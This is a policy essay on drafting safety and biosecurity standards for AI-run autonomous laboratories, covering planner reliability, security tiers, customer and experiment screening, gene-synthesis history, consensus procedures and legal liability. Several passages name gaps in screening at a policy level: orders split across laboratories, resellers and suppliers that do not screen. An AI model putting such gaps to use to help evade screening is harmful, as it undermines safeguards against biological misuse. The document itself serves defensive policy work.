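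Even a perfect planner would need interlocks, because it cannot prevent a thermocouple from slipping, a pump from jamming or a supplier from mislabeling a bottle. In *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, a GPT-driven system chose the correct weight in all ten trials of a weighing task but completed only eight, partly because the robot dropped things. Safe shutdown, information for the on-call person, operator drills and records would still be necessary for the same reason. The operational design domain would also remain, but its limits would depend on what the flask, hood and cooling can withstand, and no longer on doubts about the planner.

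Very high reliability is also hard to prove. In *National Academies Report Calls for Stronger Machine Learning Safety Standards*, Gaulin quotes the engineer George Pappas as saying that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, whereas safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion. A planner that is right 99.9 percent of the time and issues 1,000 plans a week will make about one mistake a week. To show with 95 percent confidence that it makes fewer than one dangerous mistake per million plans, a laboratory would need about three million plans without a dangerous mistake, but it would need only an afternoon to test a relay that shuts off the heater at 35 °C.

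## Writing rules for remote users and biological misuse

A standard needs separate clauses for accidental exposure and deliberate misuse, especially where outsiders can submit experiments over a network. Biologists call the prevention of the first biosafety and the prevention of the second biosecurity. A relay that shuts off a heater at 35 °C protects the laboratory regardless of who wrote the plan, but it does not stop a customer from using the laboratory to make something dangerous, because such a plan can run without a fault.

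### AutoDNA and the limits of simulation

In November 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper in *Nature* on AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that the agents search the literature, choose reagents, write code for the instruments and revise the plan after seeing the results. In one demonstration, the system used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and read it back correctly.

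AutoDNA runs its code in a simulation before sending it to the instruments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that this might catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. But the simulation cannot determine whether anyone should have the product, so a harmful plan could pass as easily as a harmless one.

Turner collects several published comments on the system. James Zou, who wrote the commentary that accompanied the paper, said, "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." He wants laboratories to screen experiments before running them. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that users are no longer involved after they set up an operation. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorization and a way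 to monitor and pause experiments.

Monitoring and pausing work best against accidents, because a person can see a leak or a jammed arm. Misuse may look like ordinary pipetting on a screen, so someone who knows what the work is for has to judge whether an experiment is misuse before it starts.

AutoDNA is not evidence that beginners can now do dangerous biology. Turner notes that people built and restocked the laboratory and fixed some equipment failures, and that the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals.

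### The Automated Laboratory Security Tiers

The most detailed proposal for biosecurity rules is in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026). The team, led from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, held 19 interviews with 21 people in late 2025. Nine were experts in biosecurity and related fields, seven worked in the biotechnology industry, and five ran or worked in automated laboratories. Earlier participants introduced some of the later ones, so they may overlook the same things.

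American biosafety rules mostly depend on the organisms a laboratory knowingly handles. Smith and colleagues instead classify a laboratory by its "latent capability", meaning what it could make if an attacker controlled it completely and got past every safeguard. A laboratory that works only with harmless organisms may own equipment that could do much more.

AST-0 is for laboratories that cannot make, modify or grow organisms, viruses, DNA or RNA. AST-1 is for laboratories that can do any of these things but have not been found to have AST-2 capabilities. AutoDNA would be at least AST-1 because it makes DNA. A laboratory belongs in AST-2 if an attacker could use it to make a disease-causing organism or to automatically engineer proteins relevant to such organisms.

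AST-2 has a low and a high category. A laboratory is more likely to be in the high category if it accepts customers' samples, ships biological material, can produce large amounts, or could easily make a pathogen. The paper leaves the exact thresholds to industry and regulators.

Each tier keeps the safeguards of the tiers below it and adds its own. AST-0 adds none to standard practice.

| Safeguard | AST-1 adds | AST-2 low adds | AST-2 high adds |
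|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Basic check, such as an institutional e-mail address | Thorough identity check, with watchlists | Alerts shared between laboratories; checks on who owns the customer and who pays |
| Orders and experiments | Screening of ordered DNA and RNA sequences | Screening of protocols; sequencing of all incoming material | Sequencing of all outgoing material |
| Computer security | Equipment inventory, software patches, stronger administrator logins | Strict control of access to every part of the network | Laboratory systems isolated from the internet; regular drills |
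| Staff | Nothing | Background checks | Two people for critical tasks; continuing reliability checks |
| Outside checks | Nothing | Regular audits and simulated attacks | Exercises that combine several kinds of attack, with a regulator watching |

Classification by capability is a good basis for a standard because it reserves expensive safeguards for the more dangerous laboratories. But laboratories that nobody has assessed go into AST-1, so a laboratory can avoid those safeguards by never asking for an assessment. Drafters should fix this, for example by setting a deadline for the first assessment and requiring another whenever the laboratory adds an instrument that lets it do a new kind of work.

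The tiers also cover only biology, so the imagined university laboratory, with its heated reactor, would be AST-0 whatever chemicals it could make. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that studies arms control, warns that cloud laboratories pose both chemical and biological weapons risks and are hard to fit into export controls. The chemistry part of a standard would need its own customer checks and list of restricted work.

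Some of the safeguards conflict with the safety clauses in the previous section. A laboratory cannot isolate its systems from the internet and also rent a planner over the internet. At AST-2 high, it would probably have to run the planner on its own computers. Installing security patches promptly conflicts with the rule that changed software must pass tests before use. One solution is to install the patch at once and allow only attended work until the tests are complete. A rule that requires two people for critical tasks must exempt emergencies, so that a student on call alone at night can stop a reactor without first finding a colleague.

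### How great the danger is now

Smith and colleagues believe that most current automated laboratories could not cause serious harm, even if an attacker controlled them. Most of the operators and biosecurity experts they interviewed thought that producing a pathogen would still take extensive work by people on site. The machines' ordinary limitations support this view. Fox and Martens describe autonomous platforms as brittle when clogs, precipitates or contamination occur, problems that experienced technicians handle routinely.

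However, no one has tested what these laboratories could make. The paper acknowledges that laboratories outside its review may be more capable and that capabilities may grow faster than expected. It proposes tests with low-risk stand-ins for dangerous organisms, but the methods need more work, so a laboratory's tier will remain an informed guess until there are results.

There are also few commercial cloud laboratories. A 2025 survey by the research organization RAND, which Smith and colleagues summarize, found 15 organizations in five countries. A forum post, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, warns that exaggerating the risk could alienate people whose help is needed for biosecurity. That is a good reason not to impose AST-2 safeguards on every laboratory with a pipetting robot, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because AST-1 requires little more than competent computer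 administration, a basic identity check and sequence screening.

### Checking the customer and the experiment

A laboratory can check who is asking, what they are asking for, or both. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) favor checking the person when the request is to use AI protein design tools. They consider keyword filters and output screening a poor fit for these tools because no one can reliably predict what a new protein will do. They propose three tiers of customer checks modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

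A standard should require both customer checks and experiment screening, because neither is enough alone. Customer checks may fail if someone else gains access to an honest scientist's account or a trusted employee turns out to be untrustworthy. Experiment screening is a second safeguard, but it may miss misuse because much of the work of concern looks like standard laboratory work, according to experts who spoke to Smith and colleagues.

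> Before running a remote user's experiment, the laboratory shall verify the identity of the person responsible and confirm that the experiment is within the work the laboratory has approved for that person. The planner shall not be able to grant or widen an approval.

The clause refers to a "person responsible" because the user may be an AI agent. An agent has no employer to contact and no career at risk, so each request must be traceable to a named person.

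*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (2026) suggests adding stronger verification to identifiers scientists already have, such as an ORCID number or an institutional e-mail address. A scientist could then prove her identity once instead of at every laboratory, which would make checks faster.

The number of experiments is a harder problem. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that a system connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months. That is about 600 a day. The mixtures were all variations on one type of reaction, so a reviewer could have approved that type and its permitted ingredients once instead of reviewing each mixture.

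A cloud laboratory that received 600 unrelated requests a day would need software to screen them before a person reviewed any. A reviewer could manage the 12 requests flagged at a rate of 2 percent, but could not carefully review the 120 flagged at 20 percent. The standard should therefore require laboratories to record how often their screening stops legitimate work.

An inspector can test the clause safely with four requests. The first comes from an unverified account, and the second from a verified user who asks for harmless work outside her approval. The third is an ordinary request that should pass. The fourth contains a harmless item that the laboratory and the inspector have agreed to treat as prohibited. Turner argues that biosecurity tests should cover the complete system and let AI agents take actions, so the inspector should send the requests through the planner as well as directly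 to the screening software.

A few clauses prevent both accidents and misuse. Smith and colleagues mention that a unit conversion error could lead a laboratory to make a dangerous quantity of a toxin it has a legitimate reason to handle. A quantity limit that the planner cannot change would stop both this error and a customer who deliberately asked for too much.

### What happened in gene synthesis

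Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with similar problems for about 20 years, mostly through voluntary rules. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes several attempts, including a consortium that seven companies formed in 2006. The companies worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

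In 2009, while a group of German companies was finishing a code of conduct under which human experts would examine doubtful orders, two large manufacturers announced a cheaper method with no human review. Critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November, the two manufacturers and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC).

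IGSC members check their customers and compare orders against a shared database of regulated pathogens. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) explains that the IGSC's protocol allows members to supply genes from those pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, nonprofit institutions and companies doing legitimate research.

Nobody can give a verified figure for how much of the market screens effectively. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, report that there is no agreed way to check whether a company's screening works. They count 19 organizations that had publicly declared compliance with the 2024 American rules, but these declarations don't show that the organizations' screening works.

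Some companies stay outside because screening costs money and customers may prefer a supplier that delivers faster and asks fewer questions. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024) also lists the difficulty of making screening work internationally and of adapting it to benchtop machines, which laboratories use to make their own DNA. Resellers create another gap because the company that makes the DNA may not know the final user. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for stronger controls, reports in *How to secure the DNA supply chain* that it received a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome at a shared office without being asked any questions.

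Governments have moved toward requiring screening, but unevenly. According to Beal and Alexanian, export control laws in more than 50 countries already make some screening necessary. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Its 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding and required suppliers to declare that they complied. A May 2025 executive order required officials to replace that framework with one that included verification and enforcement. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the order had left the next steps uncertain. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is still voluntary, while France has required licenses for specific bacterial genes since 2023.

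Industry leaders now want binding rules. The chair of the IGSC's board and a co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial cloud laboratory, signed the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Their position makes sense for business as well as security, because a company that pays for screening loses business to one that does not.

### A consortium or a consensus standard

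In 2024, two RAND researchers proposed a Cloud Laboratory Security Consortium modeled on the IGSC. Its members would share screening, customer checks and data. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who also discuss the idea, say the reason for it is that a person can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another.

A consortium has advantages here. Because there are only about 15 cloud laboratory organizations, the founders could agree on a first set of rules within months. They could also warn one another privately about a suspicious customer, which they could not do through a published document.

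The history of gene synthesis shows the weaknesses of this approach. A voluntary consortium can become inactive, its members have an interest in rules that are cheap to follow, and it cannot bind companies that never join. It would also not cover most university laboratories, which do not sell their services but may let collaborators log in remotely.

A consensus standard written by a professional society would reach those laboratories. Biosafety officers and outside scientists would vote on it alongside the companies, and a funder or insurer could require it without making anyone join a trade group. But the standard would take years to develop, and the society could not handle daily alerts about customers.

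The best arrangement is to divide the work between ABSA and a consortium. ABSA, as the proposed author of the biology part, could write the public requirements, starting with the AST-1 safeguards and a method for assessing latent capability. The consortium could run the shared alerts and try out the AST-2 safeguards at volunteer laboratories. The standard should accept membership in the consortium as one way to meet the requirement for sharing alerts, but not as proof that a laboratory meets the other requirements.

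Smith and colleagues' recommendations are compatible with this. They urge researchers and industry to work with standard-setting bodies. They expect voluntary coordination to come first, with outside verification for AST-2 laboratories, and would support mandatory rules only if voluntary adoption fails or capabilities advance materially.

### What to leave out of the published text

Consensus procedures call for openness, which is harmless in most safety standards. Publishing when a relay trips, for example, makes no one more dangerous. A biosecurity standard is different because a detailed account of what screening checks for would also help someone evade it.

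The published text should contain the duties, decision-makers' qualifications, the pass mark for tests, and how customers can appeal. It should leave out the screening database, the exact software settings, the contents of the test sets, and the weaknesses that auditors find at particular laboratories. Smith and colleagues warn that capability tests could create "misuse blueprints" if laboratories used harmful organisms. Even a safe test should not be published as step-by-step instructions. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) lists secure storage of databases of dangerous sequences as an emerging best practice, and credits it to a White House order on AI and the US health department's screening guidance.

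But laboratories cannot follow a secret rule, and committee members cannot sensibly vote on one they cannot read. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which Beal and Alexanian lead, has a partial solution for DNA orders. It sorts sequences into those that experts agree are benign, those they agree are potentially dangerous, and those in dispute. In earlier work, a group of experts agreed on 76.4 percent of sequences, disagreed on 5.1 percent, and considered the rest too poorly studied to classify. If tests use only sequences on which experts agree, no company will fail because of a sequence whose classification is unsettled.

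A laboratory standard could work the same way. An independent body would hold the test set and give vetted laboratories access to practice material. The public text would name the edition in force. A few committee members with the right expertise could read the closed part and tell the others whether it matched the published requirements.

Definitions should stay public wherever possible because mistakes in them can be serious. In 2004, the US Congress made it a crime to produce the smallpox virus without authorization. Epstein and colleagues explain that the law's definition arguably covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that an innocent order could involve them in a felony.

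### Orders split between laboratories

Even if every laboratory screens well, a customer could divide a project among several of them so that none can tell what it is for. This might happen even when each laboratory is in AST-1 and follows every clause correctly. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not fully address this problem.

In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious DNA orders and look for related orders at other companies. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* still lists a secure system for sharing warnings between companies as a proposal for the future.

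Confidentiality is a large part of the difficulty. A drug company's orders may reveal what it is working on, so it will not want a competitor's supplier to see them. An early screening program kept orders private by comparing them with a database on the supplier's own computer, but that method cannot link orders placed with different suppliers. Laboratories could share only the warnings that a human reviewer has confirmed, which would protect most customers' confidentiality but miss projects whose parts each look harmless.

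A standard can at least make cooperation possible:

> The laboratory shall record each remote user's identity, approved purpose, experiments and shipments, and shall keep these records for a stated period. It shall name a person to answer biosecurity inquiries from other laboratories and public authorities.

An inspector can test this by sending a question about a past experiment and checking whether the named person can answer it within a day. A common record format would make cases easier to compare.

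The clause cannot make a laboratory outside the standard respond to inquiries. Smith and colleagues doubt that voluntary coordination could sustain the data sharing that split orders require, and suggest involving national authorities such as the US health and agriculture departments. The standard should list split orders as a hazard it does not control. Otherwise, a laboratory might treat its certificate as evidence that its share of a larger project was harmless.

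## Running the committee, the ballot and the appeals

A safety standard affects what equipment makers can sell and what laboratories have to buy. Consensus procedures give both groups, and the people who could get hurt, a fair chance to change the text before it becomes a standard. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) sets the basic rules for these procedures, accredits the developers that write standards, and approves the results as American National Standards. The current rules, the January 2025 edition of the Essential Requirements, apply to every accredited developer, including the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) (ANSI, 2025).

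### From project notice to public comment

The developer first sends ANSI a project notice, which ANSI publishes in its bulletin, *Standards Action*. Anyone then has 30 days to comment. If someone writes that the project duplicates or conflicts with an American National Standard, the developer and the objector must organize a discussion among the interested groups within 90 days of the comment deadline.

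The committee for R15.06, the American robot safety standard, might well ask for this discussion because the new standard would also cover robot arms. Van der Hoeven (2025) explains in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that R15.06 is adapted from ISO 10218. A developer can use a gap analysis to show which hazards the robot standard does not cover. The outcome binds the developer only if the developer agrees to binding terms.

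Next, the developer forms the voting committee, which ANSI calls the consensus body. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and the developer must not impose undue financial barriers. The American Chemical Society, for example, could not reserve votes for its own members or unreasonably restrict voting to people with certain technical qualifications. A doctorate requirement that excluded an experienced technician would be hard to defend.

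Each member belongs to an interest category, such as producer, user or general interest. For a safety standard, no category should hold more than one third of the seats. ANSI describes this as the historical criterion and can approve a different formula. A committee that lacks balance has to look for more members.

The categories need careful definitions. If robot makers and companies that sell AI planners were separate categories, each could hold a third of the seats, giving vendors two thirds of the committee. ANSI forbids categories created to avoid the balance rule, but a standards developer could argue that the two kinds of company have different interests. Putting everyone who sells to autonomous laboratories in one category would be safer. A professor whose committee work is funded by a robot company would normally belong there too, because ANSI considers the interests of a member's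 employer or sponsor.

ANSI leaves most of the drafting to the committee but limits what the text may contain. A standard cannot require a proprietary product or a particular testing or training organization. The committee therefore could not require the American Chemical Society's Chemical Safety Library, but it could name the library in a footnote with the words "or the equivalent" and a statement that the committee does not endorse it. The same applies to the independent body that would hold the closed test set for biosecurity screening. If meeting a clause requires a patented interlock, the standards developer needs the patent holder's assurance that it will license the patent on reasonable terms or for free.

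ANSI then lists the draft for public comment. The comment period may overlap with the ballot, which saves time if nobody finds a serious problem. A substantive change, such as raising the permitted share of cooling capacity from 60 to 80 percent, requires another listing.

### Counting the ballot

ANSI lets each developer propose its own test for consensus. In the example in ANSI's rules, more than half of the committee must return a ballot, counting abstentions, and at least two thirds of those who vote yes or no must approve.

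Suppose a committee of 24 has eight equipment makers, eight laboratory users and eight safety or public-interest members, so that no group exceeds one third. Twenty members return ballots and two of them abstain, so the draft needs 12 of the remaining 18 votes to pass. The eight makers can block the draft by all voting no, because it can then get at most ten votes, but they can't pass it with only their own votes.

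The makers' power to block or pass a draft depends on how many of the other members vote.

| Ballots returned | Abstentions | Yes votes needed | How the eight makers vote | Result if everyone else who votes opposes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 16 | No | Passes, 16 to 8 |
| 24 | 1 | 16 | No | Fails, 15 to 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 12 | No | Fails, 10 to 8 |
| 13 | 1 | 8 | Yes | Passes, 8 to 4 |

When every member votes, the one-third limit stops any group from blocking the draft alone. But if even one of the other 16 members is absent or abstains, the makers can veto it. In the last row, the makers pass a draft that every other voter opposes. The developer could prevent this by also requiring yes votes from at least half of all members. The secretary should also chase missing ballots, especially from university members with no staff to remind them.

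### Objections, appeals and approval

Even with enough votes, a draft can't be approved until the committee has addressed any objections. Suppose a university objects to the definition of "unattended" because its on-call staff live 20 minutes away. The committee has to try to resolve the objection and tell the university in writing what it decided and why. If they still disagree, the committee has to tell the university that it has a right to appeal. It also has to report the objection to all voting members, who may then change their votes. If the vote was 12 to 6, one member switching from yes to no would defeat the draft.

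The committee does not have to give in. It might keep its ten-minute limit because a runaway reaction develops faster than anyone can drive across town.

An appeal goes first to the developer. ANSI requires developers to hear procedural appeals but lets them choose whether to hear appeals on other grounds. The university could therefore argue that the committee ignored its evidence, but it might have no right to argue that 20 minutes is a better limit than ten. The university also has to show that the decision harms it. Any fee must be reasonable, and there must be a way to request a waiver.

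After the developer has dealt with any appeals, ANSI's Board of Standards Review checks the record, mainly to see whether the developer followed its procedures and tried to resolve objections. The board can also reject a standard that is unfair or contrary to the public interest. It does not repeat the heat calculations, so its approval is not evidence that an interlock temperature is right. A few developers with excellent records can approve their own standards, subject to audits.

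The developer has six months to publish the approved standard. It normally has to revise or reaffirm the text within five years, and ANSI's approval expires after ten years if the developer has done neither.

### Where ISO and IEC differ

International standards follow separate rules. According to *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), one set of procedures took effect for both ISO and IEC on October 5, 2026. The table compares those procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026) with ANSI's.

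| Question | ANSI | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | Individuals or organizations on a balanced committee | National standards bodies, one vote each |
| What passes? | In ANSI's example, two thirds of yes and no votes | Two thirds of votes from participating members, and no more than one quarter of all votes negative |
| Which negative votes count? | All, in ANSI's example | Those with technical comments |
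| Who can appeal? | Anyone directly affected | National bodies |
| What can they appeal? | Procedure; technical appeals are optional | Procedural or technical matters, with limits |
| When is the first review? | Within five years | Within five years |

The quarter rule makes ISO's test stricter. If 18 participating countries voted 12 to 6 for a draft, it would fail because a third of the votes were negative. It would need at least 14 votes in favor. A laboratory user also has to persuade a national body to take up an objection in ISO, but can submit one directly under ANSI's rules.

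ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets this description. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but it is not a veto. Work continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote.

### Who is missing from the room

Even when a committee is formally open to everyone, some people can take part more easily than others. A compliance officer at a robot company can spend ten days a year on a committee as part of the job, while a laboratory technician needs a supervisor's permission and someone to cover the work. A graduate student may finish her degree and leave before the final ballot.

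The available evidence from robotics is consistent with this concern but does not show that companies captured the process. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, reports that most of the 160 members of the group that revised ISO 10218 came from industry, with others from testing laboratories and universities. She led the group and works for a robot maker. But "industry" includes companies that use robots, and her article does not count makers and users separately.

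The committee should include companies because they know how their equipment fails. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that members with a financial interest make a valuable contribution if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and acts in good faith. To keep the committee balanced, the developer should pay for members who would otherwise be missing. Eight technicians and academics at $500 each a day for ten days a year would cost $40,000 annually. ANSI requires disclosure of such payments so that the developer can check whether they affect a member's category. The developer could also give a seat to a graduate student organization, which can send a new representative when the first one graduates.

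### How agreement can weaken the text

The easiest way to win a reluctant vote is to make a clause vague. The draft clause on automated additions limits heat release to 60 percent of measured cooling capacity. An equipment maker whose reactor reaches 75 percent might propose "an adequate margin of cooling capacity" instead. Everyone could vote for that wording, but two inspectors might then reach different verdicts on the same reactor.

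The objection may still be useful. If the maker's reactor has a second cooling circuit, for example, the committee could add a separate limit for reactors with backup cooling. Before the vote, an inspector who is not on the committee should try to apply each amended clause to an example laboratory. If the inspector cannot tell whether the laboratory passes, the committee should rewrite the clause or leave it out. Neither ANSI nor ISO requires unanimity, so a chair can accept a few negative votes to keep a limit that works.

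### Development time and the pace of AI

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years. DIN's *Robotics* project page says it began at the end of May 2017 and lists drafts of the first part from 2020 and 2021, and two more from 2024. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) record gives a due date of August 2022 and a publication date of February 2025. Manufacturers then needed time to change their products. Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to remain in place until about spring 2027, almost ten years after the revision began.

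In October 2024, ISO approved a project to write guidance on the standard's second part, and its *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (2026) page still lists the guidance as a draft.

OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the revision's original due date. *LabSafety Bench* dates from 2024, months before ISO published the standard, and the AI models it tested are already old. A clause about the weaknesses of one generation of planners could be obsolete before its first ballot. Slow development matters less for a rule about a relay, because a heater that fails to switch off is as dangerous now as it was in 2017.

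ISO 10218 took longer than some other standards. ASSP, for example, finished its risk management standard in about two years. ISO and IEC now cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The deadline should discourage delays, but a committee could drop difficult clauses to meet it.

Ballots also set a minimum time for developing a standard. At ISO's default lengths, the votes on the proposal, the enquiry draft and the final draft, plus the consultation on the committee draft, take 38 weeks in total. Drafting and answering comments take additional time.

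### Faster routes

ISO and IEC offer several types of document that are quicker to produce than a full standard. A technical specification needs only one eight-week ballot and approval from two thirds of the participating members that vote. A publicly available specification also has an eight-week ballot but needs only a simple majority. It can be an existing document from an outside organization, so a committee could adopt the American Chemical Society's guideline once laboratories have tried it. An international workshop agreement comes from a workshop instead of the usual committee process and would suit a narrow subject, such as the minimum contents of an event record.

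Publicly available specifications and workshop agreements have weaknesses. Both last at most six years, after which ISO or IEC must convert or withdraw them. ISO and IEC also permit competing publicly available specifications on the same subject, so a Chinese association and an American society could each get one approved, and laboratories would have to choose between them.

For an American standard, continuous maintenance is more promising. Anyone can propose a change to any clause at any time, and the committee considers proposals on a published schedule. The developer does not have to file a new project notice for each revision. AARST (2026), whose consortium writes radon standards, has such procedures, including a proposal form and time limits. Every change still needs public comment and a vote, so an urgent correction might take six months, even if nobody appeals.

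The committee could also divide the standard into a stable core and an annex that it revises often. The core would cover interlocks, safe shutdown and operator drills. The annex would contain the rules for approving planners and the set of test plans that a changed planner must pass. The committee would review the annex every year and the core every five years.

Requirements in an annex must still go to ballot, because ANSI does not allow text that has not gone through the consensus process to contain requirements needed for compliance. Staff could update an explanatory example on their own, but not a pass mark. ISO has a similar option, the amendment, which opens only part of a document for comment. ISO permits two separate amendments before the committee must publish a new edition, so an annex that changed every year would use them up in two years.

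Annual changes would also take up laboratories' time. If each new annex required every planner to be retested, small groups might stop following the standard. The committee should apply most changes only when a laboratory next replaces its planner, and require immediate retesting only when an accident or test result reveals a serious danger.

### Antitrust risk

Standards committees bring competitors together to decide which products are acceptable. If members use that power to shut out a rival, the society may have to pay damages. The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In 1971, Hydrolevel, which sold a version with a time delay, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers.

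A McDonnell & Miller vice president was vice chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on heating boilers. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking whether the boiler code allowed a time delay. The society's staff forwarded the letter to the chairman, who wrote the answer himself. The answer suggested that devices with a time delay were unsafe, and a staff member signed it on the society's letterhead without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

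When Hydrolevel complained, the society replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but Hydrolevel continued to lose business and eventually sold everything except its lawsuit for salvage value. The Supreme Court held the society liable, despite its nonprofit status, because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it. The society was liable even if they had acted only for their own benefit.

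A committee on autonomous laboratories could easily receive a similar letter. A company might ask whether a competitor's software counts as an interlock, and an informal "no" from the chair could cost the competitor a large sale. Electrical Contractor reports that many standards developers tightened their procedures after the case. At the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a formal interpretation must now answer a yes-or-no question about the literal text, and the whole technical committee votes on it. A new committee should adopt the same rule, exclude members who sell competing products from the vote, and publish every answer.

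In the second case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a vote on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in the National Electrical Code. An expert panel at the NFPA had approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting to enter the code. Steel conduit makers and their sales agents filled the meeting with new members recruited only to vote against it, and the proposal failed.

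The plastic conduit maker sued Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit producer, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million before tripling, according to Judge Lumbard's appeal court opinion. Allied Tube claimed the immunity that protects people who lobby governments, since many states and cities adopted the code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed because the NFPA was a private association whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition. Following the letter of the association's rules did not make the scheme lawful.

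The case shows why a standards developer should not let a crowd at an annual meeting overturn the work of a balanced committee, although the NFPA was not the defendant. The developer should finalize the list of voters before each ballot and publish their employers and sponsors. If a committee rejects a product, it should record the technical reason and the test the product failed. Performance clauses also help because a new kind of interlock can pass the test even if nobody on the committee makes one.

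Tripled damages in an antitrust suit could ruin a small society. Before the first meeting, the society should ask an antitrust lawyer whether it can register for any statutory limit on damages, and whether that limit would also protect its volunteers.

### Negligence

Someone injured in a laboratory could also sue the society for leaving out a precaution. William Snyder, who had contracted HIV from a transfusion, sued the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for its member blood banks, for not recommending an additional screening test. In 1996, the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* that the association owed patients a duty of ordinary care and had breached it. The jury had found the association 30 percent liable.

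The association's influence mattered a great deal. Blood banks, hospitals and patients relied on it, and it had dominated standards in the field for years. In *William v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*, another publication of the same New Jersey Supreme Court decision, a dissenting judge agreed that the association owed patients a duty, but thought its almost governmental role should protect it from liability for negligence as long as it acted in good faith.

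A California court reached the opposite result from New Jersey's majority. Reed Smith's *Bad Blood* (2000) reports that in *N.N.V.*, the court found that the same association owed the patient no duty of care, partly because the harm was not foreseeable enough. An American society therefore cannot assume it is safe from such claims, or that it would lose one.

The first edition of a standard for autonomous laboratories would probably carry less risk than the blood association's standards because few people would depend on it yet. The risk would grow as more laboratories adopted the standard. It would also grow if the committee did nothing after several laboratories reported the same near miss, because the next accident would be easier to foresee.

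Good records are the best procedural protection. For each important limit, the committee should keep the evidence it considered, the objections and the reasons for its decision. It should also set a deadline for reviewing new accident reports and state which hazards the standard does not control. A plaintiff's lawyer may use these records to show that the committee knew about a danger, but a society that documented its reasons is still in a better position than one that cannot explain its choice.

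A committee that tries to avoid negligence suits can make an antitrust suit more likely. It might ban every interlock that relies on software, and a company that sells a good one could then accuse its competitors of shutting it out. If the committee instead tests the interlock and publishes the results, it can use the same evidence to respond to the company or to an injured student.

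## Connecting a voluntary standard to regulation

A voluntary standard gains legal force when a body with authority over laboratories, such as a regulator, a funder or a court, uses it. The society that wrote the standard cannot give it legal force, but the standard's wording can make it easier or harder for these bodies to do so. The table lists the main routes in the United States and the European Union.

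| Route | Who acts | What changes for a laboratory | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A regulator, state or city | A named edition becomes a legal duty | The edition goes out of date but stays law |
| Good engineering practice | OSHA, under its process safety rule | Following the standard counts toward compliance | Few laboratories hold enough chemicals for the rule to apply |
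| General duty clause | OSHA, often after a complaint or accident | The standard helps show that the employer should have controlled a hazard | Some universities and students fall outside OSHA's reach |
| Department of Energy safety rule | The department and the contractor that runs the laboratory | The contractor must keep the promises in its approved safety program | Contractors may promise as little as possible |
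| Funding condition | A research funder | The laboratory must comply to keep its grants | Privately funded laboratories can ignore it |
| Harmonized standard | The European Commission | The law presumes that equipment built to the standard is safe in the ways it covers | It says little about how laboratories use the equipment |
| Negligence suit | An injured person and a court | Ignoring the standard is evidence of carelessness | It comes after the injury |

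### Incorporation by reference and the exposure limits of 1971

To incorporate a standard by reference, a federal regulator proposes a rule that names an edition, takes public comment and publishes the final rule. The regulator can then penalize anyone who breaks the rule. Later editions have no legal effect until the regulator changes the rule. OSHA can overlook a technical violation when a laboratory follows a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. But OSHA has no equally easy remedy if the old edition proves too weak.

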